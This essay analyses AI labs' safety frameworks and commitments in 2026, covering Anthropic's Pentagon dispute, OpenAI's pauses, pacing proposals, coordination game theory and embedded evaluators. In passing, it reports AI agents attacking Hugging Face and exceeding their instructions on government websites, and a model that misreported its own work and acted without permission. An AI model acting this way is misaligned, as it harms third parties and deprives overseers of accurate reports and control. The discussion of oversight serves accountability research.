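The 75 percent figure may make the frameworks look worse than they are, because it excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings are a little under half of about 480 material changes. But new commitments are not necessarily strong ones, and the study gives every change the same weight, so losing a promise to pause counts no more than losing a promise to review the framework every six months.

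The most serious limitation is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model assisted with the first pass, and the only other coders who checked the results were Claude models. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies whose revisions the study covers. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 cases, they agreed well with Zhu on whether a change was material. Agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was about 0.6 on a standard scale, below the 0.667 usually needed for even tentative conclusions. The two models' strict rates for this sample were 52 and 55 percent, somewhat lower than Zhu's 58 percent.

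The lenient figure is especially sensitive to judgement. It fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict figure fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Under the lenient standard, the rates for weakenings and strengthenings are also nearly equal, at 33 and 30 percent. Developers therefore seem to describe weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, but there is little evidence that they omit weakenings entirely more often. Zhu stresses that silence does not prove an intention to conceal, and had no comparable figures for other industries. It seems safe to conclude that a developer's summary of its own revision is a poor substitute for comparing the two texts, but the exact percentages are less certain.

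### What separates an honest revision from a broken promise?

Advance notice gives people who relied on a promise time to object or protect themselves. Under its own rules, Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so it can give no advance notice. According to Thomas, many employees could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it. In between, Anthropic published version 2.2 and repeated its public commitment on the first page. A company can't announce every idea its staff discuss, but it could publish a serious proposal to weaken a promise some months before adopting it. The treaty banning landmines requires countries to give six months' notice before leaving.

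A full list of changes prevents a lab from hiding a minor retreat behind a major one that it explains at length. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, which would go further than current Californian and European rules. This would take little effort, because the people revising a framework already have both versions. A marked-up copy would supply most of the list, though readers would still have to decide which edits matter.

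A lab's reason for revising a promise is more convincing if the lab could have included it in the original promise without making the promise less valuable to the people who relied on it. "We will change our tests as the science improves" meets this standard, and so does much of what Anthropic learned about the difficulty of measuring biological risk. But an employee who joined because of the promise to pause might have decided differently if it had included "We will stop promising to pause if our competitors don't follow", so that reason fails. Anthropic could also have foreseen competition in 2023, since it wrote an escape clause for an extreme form of it that year.

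Timing may be the most informative test of whether a lab is principled. Suppose observers think a lab is equally likely to be principled or an opportunist, and that either kind will weaken a certain rule once in the next two years. A principled lab weakens it on finding a flaw, which is equally likely to happen at any time. An opportunist has a 75 percent chance of weakening it in the three months before a release that the rule would block. The probability that the lab is principled falls to 14 percent if it weakens the rule during those three months, and rises to 78 percent if it does so at any other time.

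Anthropic's revisions give mixed evidence on this test. Version 2.2 relaxed the insider requirement eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under level 3 safeguards. Version 3.0 left a longer gap, coming nearly nine months before Anthropic said it had met its automated-research threshold. But two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had already written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a lower research threshold in the old policy. Version 3.4 then revised the definition of automated research on 8 July, a week before the date for which METR thought a crossing plausible. Anthropic's explanation that the threshold had been hard to define is believable, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is clarifying a threshold or moving one it is about to reach.

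A lab could remove much of this doubt by agreeing to delay any weakening of its policy until after its next major model release, while letting changes that strengthen the policy apply at once. It would then have to release at least one model under the rule it wanted to change. If a real emergency made that too dangerous, it could use an escape clause and accept the consequences.

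## Has any lab kept a principle at real cost, and what did it gain?

Almost every safety promise that AI companies have clearly kept required little sacrifice. But in 2026, two labs gave up something they plainly wanted. Anthropic turned down contract terms that the American military insisted on, and OpenAI paused training and later cancelled the release of a model it had planned to launch within weeks. How much outsiders can learn from these decisions depends on whether an opportunist would have made them too, so what the labs gained matters as much as what they gave up.

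### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was generally willing to do military work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, reposted by Jacobine (2026), Amodei wrote that the company had been the first frontier lab to deploy models on the government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Anthropic had also loosened its terms for national security customers. But its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

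In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Stands Firm Against Demands for Its Technology by the Pentagon*, he threatened that if the company refused, he would end a $200 million contract, label it a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force it to remove its safeguards.

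Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei said it could not "in good conscience accede" (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, 2026). Earlier that day, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had written that the military had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, according to DW. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who would decide what counted as "autonomous" or "surveillance". Anthropic complained that the military's compromise wording came with "legalese" that would let the military disregard the limits "at will" (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026).

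President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's designation by two votes to one, with the majority finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

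On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued, among other things, that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the full court takes the case.

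### What did rivals do?

Anthropic's competitors took the work. xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" terms for classified systems a few days before the deadline. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement on the night of 27 February, hours after the deadline. Altman had said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits. He said the new contract respected them, though it also allowed use for all lawful purposes. After heavy criticism, OpenAI added explicit wording about surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Google later agreed to classified work too.

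OpenAI's deal shows that Anthropic had a third option, which was to sign a contract with ambiguous wording, keep the money, and tell the public that its limits were intact. An opportunist would probably have found that hard to resist.

### What did the refusal cost, and what did it bring in?

The contract itself was a small part of Anthropic's business. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. That was less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue that February, which was about $14 billion.

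The supply-chain label threatened far more, because military contractors might drop Claude too, and other customers might follow to be safe. Anthropic's finance chief told the California court in March that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company was trying to show serious harm, and its estimate depended on how broadly customers read the order. In April, Anthropic reported annualised revenue above $30 billion. It may still have missed out on billions, but nobody outside the company can identify the loss when revenue is growing so fast.

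The clearest gain came from consumers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart the day after the deadline, and Anthropic reported record sign-ups. About 420,000 extra subscribers paying $20 a month would match the most the contract could have paid in a year. Anthropic did not say how many subscribers the dispute brought in, and it had run a large advertising campaign that month, so the growth can't all be attributed to the refusal.

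Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees also signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over its Pentagon deal. It is unknown how many people Anthropic hired as a result, but its management had reason to expect some. Amodei wrote in November that many recruits had joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the firms they turned down why. A lab that understands this effect so well can count on it when deciding whether to refuse a customer.

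### The government's case

A supplier that keeps a veto over how the military uses its product is a risk to the military, even if the supplier is sincere. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, takes the appeals court's ruling to mean that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Elected officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters and courts for how they use force. Software also differs from a tank in that its maker may be able to change it after delivery, and the court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

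Suppose a lawful order conflicts with the supplier's limits in one year out of ten. A supplier that always keeps to its limits will fail the military about once a decade, while one that gives way for money never will. If the two are otherwise equal, the military should prefer the second. Anthropic's refusal in February gave the Pentagon stronger evidence that the company would refuse again. Its reputation worked as the models predict, but the Pentagon didn't want a supplier that would refuse.

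The argument is a strong reason to choose another supplier but a weaker one for the label, since the Pentagon could have let the contract end. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and another treated it as essential to national security. Anthropic also told the California court that it could not switch off or alter a model already running on the military's classified systems. A defence ministry also values some principles in its suppliers, because it needs them not to hide faults or sell its secrets.

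Anthropic argued in its petition that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, fewer labs may write limits on military use into their contracts. Any lab that does so and keeps to them will give much stronger evidence of its commitment to its principles than before, because the risk of punishment is now widely known.

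### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in 2026, for different reasons. Only one of these decisions clearly followed from a rule it had already published.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Postponed GPT-5.6 | Concerns raised by the US government | Weeks, until 9 July |
| July | Paused some training | Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerous | Two weeks |
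| 7 August | Slowed the development and release of GPT-6 Astra | A possible "Critical" cyber capability under its own framework | 27 days from the finding to the release |
| 25 September | Paused training of its latest models | Agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites | Four weeks |
| 28 September | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed internal safety tests | For good, with a successor after seven weeks |

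*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) describes the delay to GPT-5.6. The delay is weak evidence about OpenAI's principles because the government had raised the concerns that led to it.

The August case is more informative. OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached that threshold for cyberattacks, and it slowed work on the model, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a late stage of training in which a model learns from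 the results of its actions) on the company's latest models intended for release. The pause had ended by 18 August, so it began before the finding about Astra, and OpenAI gave the Hugging Face attack as another reason for slowing down. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that it could control the results. It wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays", and that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

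OpenAI slowed Astra on preliminary evidence, which partly answers Karnofsky's worry that a lab facing a compulsory pause would avoid finding that a model had crossed its threshold. But some Astra training that met the new security requirements continued, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model on 3 September and limited its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

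OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month. After the Hugging Face attack, politicians were asking whether it could control its own systems, and California law allowed penalties if it ignored its published framework. A company acting only in its own interest might well have slowed down too.

OpenAI was under even more pressure in September, when it had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. It paused training of its latest models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. It resumed on 23 October after barring internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

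Three days after that pause began, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was more capable than its predecessors, but that it was less honest with users about what it had done than the previous version and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. She named no published threshold that the model had failed, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI will hold the next model to the same bar.

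The cancellation cost OpenAI perhaps only four to six weeks of sales from one intermediate version. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI published a safety report on a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. The cancelled version would also have been a poor product, since few businesses want an agent that misreports its own work. OpenAI announced the cancellation the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House, when looking responsible was especially useful.

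However, Trump had said days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI could probably have released the model without White House opposition. Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision to halt the rollout. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University called it "great news" but wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions would not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

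### Other costly refusals

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Amodei has said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue, more than the Pentagon contract was worth. The policy fitted the company's long-standing support for export controls. It also pleased many people in Washington and made it harder for Chinese labs to train their own models on Claude's answers. The revenue figure comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check which customers it turned away.

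In 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit the AI principles it had published four months earlier. But it also said it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, and most observers expected Amazon to win. If Google had a 10 percent chance of winning, it gave up about $1 billion in expected revenue over ten years. The withdrawal calmed thousands of employees who had protested against an earlier military project. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

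In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years, citing the need for more safety tests (OECD, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2025). Altman pointed out that nobody can take back a model's weights once they are public. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later. Because the model was free, the delay cost OpenAI almost no sales.

### Would an opportunist have done the same?

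The table gives a rough guess for each case, then applies the earlier arithmetic to observers who initially see a 10 percent chance that the company is a commitment type. The guesses are open to dispute, but the ranking is probably more reliable than the numbers.

| Decision | Had the company published the rule first? | Chance that an opportunist would have done it | Observers' belief afterwards |
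|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Yes | 25% | 31% |
| Anthropic cuts off Chinese-owned firms | Only in general terms | 50% | 18% |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra in August | Yes | 60% | 16% |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | No | 70% | 14% |
| Google withdraws from JEDI | Yes | 80% | 12% |
| OpenAI delays its open-weight model | No | 90% | 11% |

This section starts with the Pentagon dispute partly because outsiders could see the pressure on Anthropic to give in. Hegseth's deadline and threats were public, so people didn't have to rely on Anthropic's account of what it was risking. Other labs accepted terms that Anthropic turned down, which also suggests that refusing was not the obvious commercial choice.

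Still, 25 percent may be too low an estimate of the chance that an opportunist would have refused. xAI had no reputation for caution to protect, whereas Anthropic had presented itself to staff and customers as the careful lab and would have lost more by giving in. Its lawyers may also have expected to win in court. If an opportunist with Anthropic's brand would have refused half the time, the refusal raises observers' belief that Anthropic is principled to only 18 percent.

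### Does a reputation for one principle carry over to another?

On 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic published the version of its scaling policy that dropped its promise to pause. In one week it gave up one well-known commitment and risked billions of dollars to keep another. It is hard to explain both decisions by asking only whether Anthropic is "principled".

Downs and Jones's theory of treaties offers a better approach. A state that breaks one agreement loses trust mainly in its other agreements that face similar pressures and that it values no more than the one it broke. Keeping its promise to pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading labs, which is probably worth far more to it than the business it risked with the Pentagon. Dropping that promise is therefore weak evidence that it would abandon the principles it kept with the Pentagon.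 Likewise, its refusal of the Pentagon's terms is weak evidence that it would ever stop building models while competitors carried on.

The two principles also serve different purposes. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would achieve little because less careful rivals would continue. It kept its limits with the Pentagon even though the same argument applied there, since the Pentagon soon had other suppliers. A company can refuse to take part in something even if the refusal doesn't prevent it. A pause is useful mainly for its effect on the outcome, so it loses much of its value when rivals don't follow.

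Suppose observers see a 30 percent chance that a lab is equally committed to all its principles, and otherwise treat its commitment to each one as independent. If the Pentagon dispute raises their confidence in Anthropic's limits on use from 10 to 31 percent, their confidence in its other promises should rise only to about 16 percent. Any direct evidence about those promises, such as the retreat from the pause, could easily outweigh that increase.

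Events in August support this caution. Anthropic had the stronger reputation for safety, and OpenAI had a record of late reports and a disputed pledge of computing power. Yet OpenAI paused, while Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios called this a "script flip". Anthropic's safeguards may have been good enough, so its decision wasn't necessarily less careful. But anyone who had used the labs' general reputations to predict which one would pause would have been wrong.

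## Can reputation support an agreement among rivals to slow down?

A lab that slows down alone may lose its lead to a competitor. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of several labs discussed slowing down together, which could work only if each believed the others' promises.

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He said AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also pointed to an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

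"Pacing" here means taking enough time to make each model safe while training continues. Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, frontier labs would give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so outsiders could check whether each lab kept its commitments. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult without government support, since antitrust law restricts agreements among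 competitors to hold back their products.

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which owns xAI) joined Anthropic in endorsing a possible pause, as Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*. Altman also promised outside evaluators "employee level" access to OpenAI. A company gives up almost nothing by endorsing a possible pause, so the endorsements were close to cheap talk.

Amodei went further in a follow-up essay on 30 November, proposing a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Anthropic had also delayed the next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted the time mainly to protect the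 model's weights and improve its alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reported that Amodei himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14-day promise "lame" and imagined six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add less than three months in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, much closer to the year or two that Amodei hoped for. These figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with older models while they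 waited.

The six-week delay was a larger sacrifice. Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up half its lead. But Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. That gain makes it easier to imagine an opportunist choosing a similar delay.

| Part of the plan | Who had accepted it by early December 2026 | Penalty for breaking it |
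|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, and OpenAI in a narrower form | Criticism only |
| A wait before new models help to improve later ones | Anthropic, for 14 days, as an experiment | Criticism only |
| Joint limits on the pace of progress | Nobody | None |
| A federal law on pacing | Congress had not passed one | None |
| Limits agreed with China | Nobody | None |

### Why did the plan meet so much distrust?

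Olson argued that a quick pause was unlikely because few people trusted the AI companies or the safety experts close to them. Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while preparing to sell shares to the public. Many safety organisations employed former staff of the labs or accepted free use of their models. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere, but noted that the proposals would also help Anthropic's business in the long run.

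Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also granted that Amodei meant what he wrote, but objected that Anthropic could revise any proposal that became inconvenient. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, which was a reason to take this objection seriously.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued more specifically that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve those labs' lead. Amodei had given this argument some support by writing that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

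Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its rules. If every lab must delay each new model by three months, the gaps between them stay the same. But Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar rule for the whole industry would let trailing labs catch up. Amodei also answered doubts about Anthropic's motives by claiming that it had repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. The pretraining delay fits that claim, though he did not show how much the company had lost overall.

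Even if the charge is right, it is mainly an objection to an agreement's fairness. Leading labs that benefit from a slowdown have more reason to keep to it, but labs that are behind have less reason to join, and a single capable lab outside the agreement could make the others abandon it.

### How sure does each lab need to be?

A simple game shows what the labs would have to believe about each other. Two labs have pledged to slow down, and each now decides whether to keep its pledge. Both would rather slow down together than win a dangerous race. The table gives one lab's payoffs.

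| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 3 | 2 |

If the lab thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Holding back pays if

4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3

Neither lab wants to betray a rival that keeps its word, so this is a trust dilemma. But if each lab sees a 60 percent chance that the other will hold back, both will race and earn 2 each, although they could have earned 4 each if both had held back.

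A good reputation can raise p above the threshold. If a commitment type would certainly keep the pledge and an opportunist would keep it half the time, a lab that thinks its rival has a 10 percent chance of being a commitment type puts p at 55 percent and races. In the earlier example of easy and hard promises, one promise kept under high temptation raised that 10 percent to 36. That increase would bring p to 68 percent, just enough for the lab to hold back. If the record concerned a different kind of promise and raised the estimate only to 16 percent, p would be 58 percent and the lab would still race.

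Both labs need a good record, and each record strengthens the other. In this game, an opportunist will hold back if it expects the other lab to do so. So when one lab becomes more trustworthy, its rival becomes more likely to hold back too, whatever the rival's character, and distrust can spread in the same way.

More rivals make the problem harder. If four labs sign and one defector is enough to end the agreement, each lab must be two-thirds sure that all three others will comply. If the others decide independently, each lab needs to be about 87 percent sure of each one.

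Verification reduces a lab's loss from trusting a rival that races. If the lab can detect the racing partway through the period, it can race too, and both labs then earn payoffs at the joint-racing rate for the rest of the period.

| When the lab detects a breach | Payoff from holding back alone | Payoff from racing alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 0 | 3 | 67% |
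| Halfway through | 1 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.5 | 2.25 | 22% |

Faster detection can also make holding back worthwhile when trust alone is not enough. If a breakthrough makes racing alone worth 5, a lab gains by cheating even when it is certain that its rival will hold back, and only the value of future dealings could restrain it. But if the rival would notice halfway through, racing alone is worth only 3.5, and holding back is again the better choice for a lab that is at least 67 percent confident its rival will do the same. The calculation assumes that the honest lab can respond at once and that the cheat keeps no lasting lead, so it probably somewhat overstates the benefit of verification.

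Sanctions directly lower the payoff from cheating. In the race model by Han and colleagues, they work better when they target developers who break a pledge. Punishing everyone who skips precautions can leave society worse off when the risk of disaster is low, because it slows useful work. The autumn proposals included pledges but almost no sanctions, so these results offer them limited support.

### The first months of embedded evaluation

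Evaluators working at Anthropic have already given outsiders information they would not otherwise have had. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

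In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company added in the private version, which METR could read, that it had plausibly already exceeded that factor. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between the two versions is small, but nobody could have found it by reading only what Anthropic published.

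METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Weapons inspections face the same trade-off between sharing evidence and protecting sensitive information. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. Without that right, an evaluator's reassuring summary would be worth much less.

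In October Anthropic gave METR more regular access. Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what an evaluator needs, including expertise and financial independence.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture fits its standard of independence less well. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) noted that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding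 would be better.

Karpf compared this kind of monitoring with Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Bank supervisors work inside banks because governments require it, whereas a lab can ask a voluntary evaluator to leave. Karpf also expected poorly paid evaluators to start applying for jobs at the companies they were checking. Accenture is less vulnerable to financial pressure than a small non-profit would be, because even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3 percent of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. But it also has a commercial interest in selling Claude to its clients.

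OpenAI appears to have given evaluators less access than Altman promised. On 16 November, nine weeks after his pledge, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than "employee level" access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its White House commitments and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

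| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Time or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in training, and OpenAI's monitoring | Its largest reinforcement-learning run at first |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

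OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its limits as essential to the deal. The right soon became useful. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a definite answer.

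OpenAI may widen access in a later phase. For now, a competitor deciding whether to trust OpenAI to slow down has a recent example of a broad promise that became narrower. Most of these evaluators would also do little to help enforce a slowdown, because they study whether models behave well, while a pacing agreement needs someone to measure how fast each lab is moving. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to that kind of measurement.

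### What do the White House Accord and disclosure laws add?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extended some of these ideas to more companies. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of protection: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

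Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they have standards to audit against. These deadlines are easy to check and fairly cheap to meet, so a company that meets them will reveal little about how it would behave when tempted to break its commitments. It will still lose credibility if it misses them. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

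California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, which should make silent revisions somewhat riskier. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents.

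California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 18 minutes. The EU can fine the same company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or $900 million. Neither law requires a lab to slow down because its rivals have agreed to. But the reports they require could help expose a lab that was secretly racing, and a lab that lied in them would risk fines as well as its reputation.

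### Insiders, deposits and costly signals

Employees may notice a secret race before any evaluator does. If 50 people know about a breach and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance of at least one report would be 92 percent. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so the true increase could be much smaller.

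SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks. It also forbids them to retaliate against employees who warn of such risks, but this protection mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on an ordinary training team may not qualify. Companies can also discourage disclosure through contracts. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the report.

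A deposit would give labs a financial reason to keep their word. In the game above, if each lab puts up a sum worth 1 and loses it to the other by breaking the pledge alone, racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 1. A lab then needs to be only 33 percent confident that the other will hold back, down from 67 percent. The deposit has to be large when cheating is hard to detect. If a secret lead is worth $10 billion and the chance of getting caught is 50 percent, only a deposit above $20 billion would deter a lab that cared solely about money. Someone also has to decide when a lab has forfeited its deposit, and the labs would have to trust that judge more than they trust each other. No frontier lab has publicly put up such a deposit for a slowdown.

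Well before the current race, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended ten ways to make AI developers' claims checkable, including outside audits, rewards for finding flaws, shared records of incidents and precise measurement of the computing power used in a project. Red-teaming, another of its recommendations, has since become routine at the leading labs, but audits are only beginning. Precise measurement of computing power would help a pacing agreement most, because a lab could use the measurements to show that it had not secretly started a large training run.

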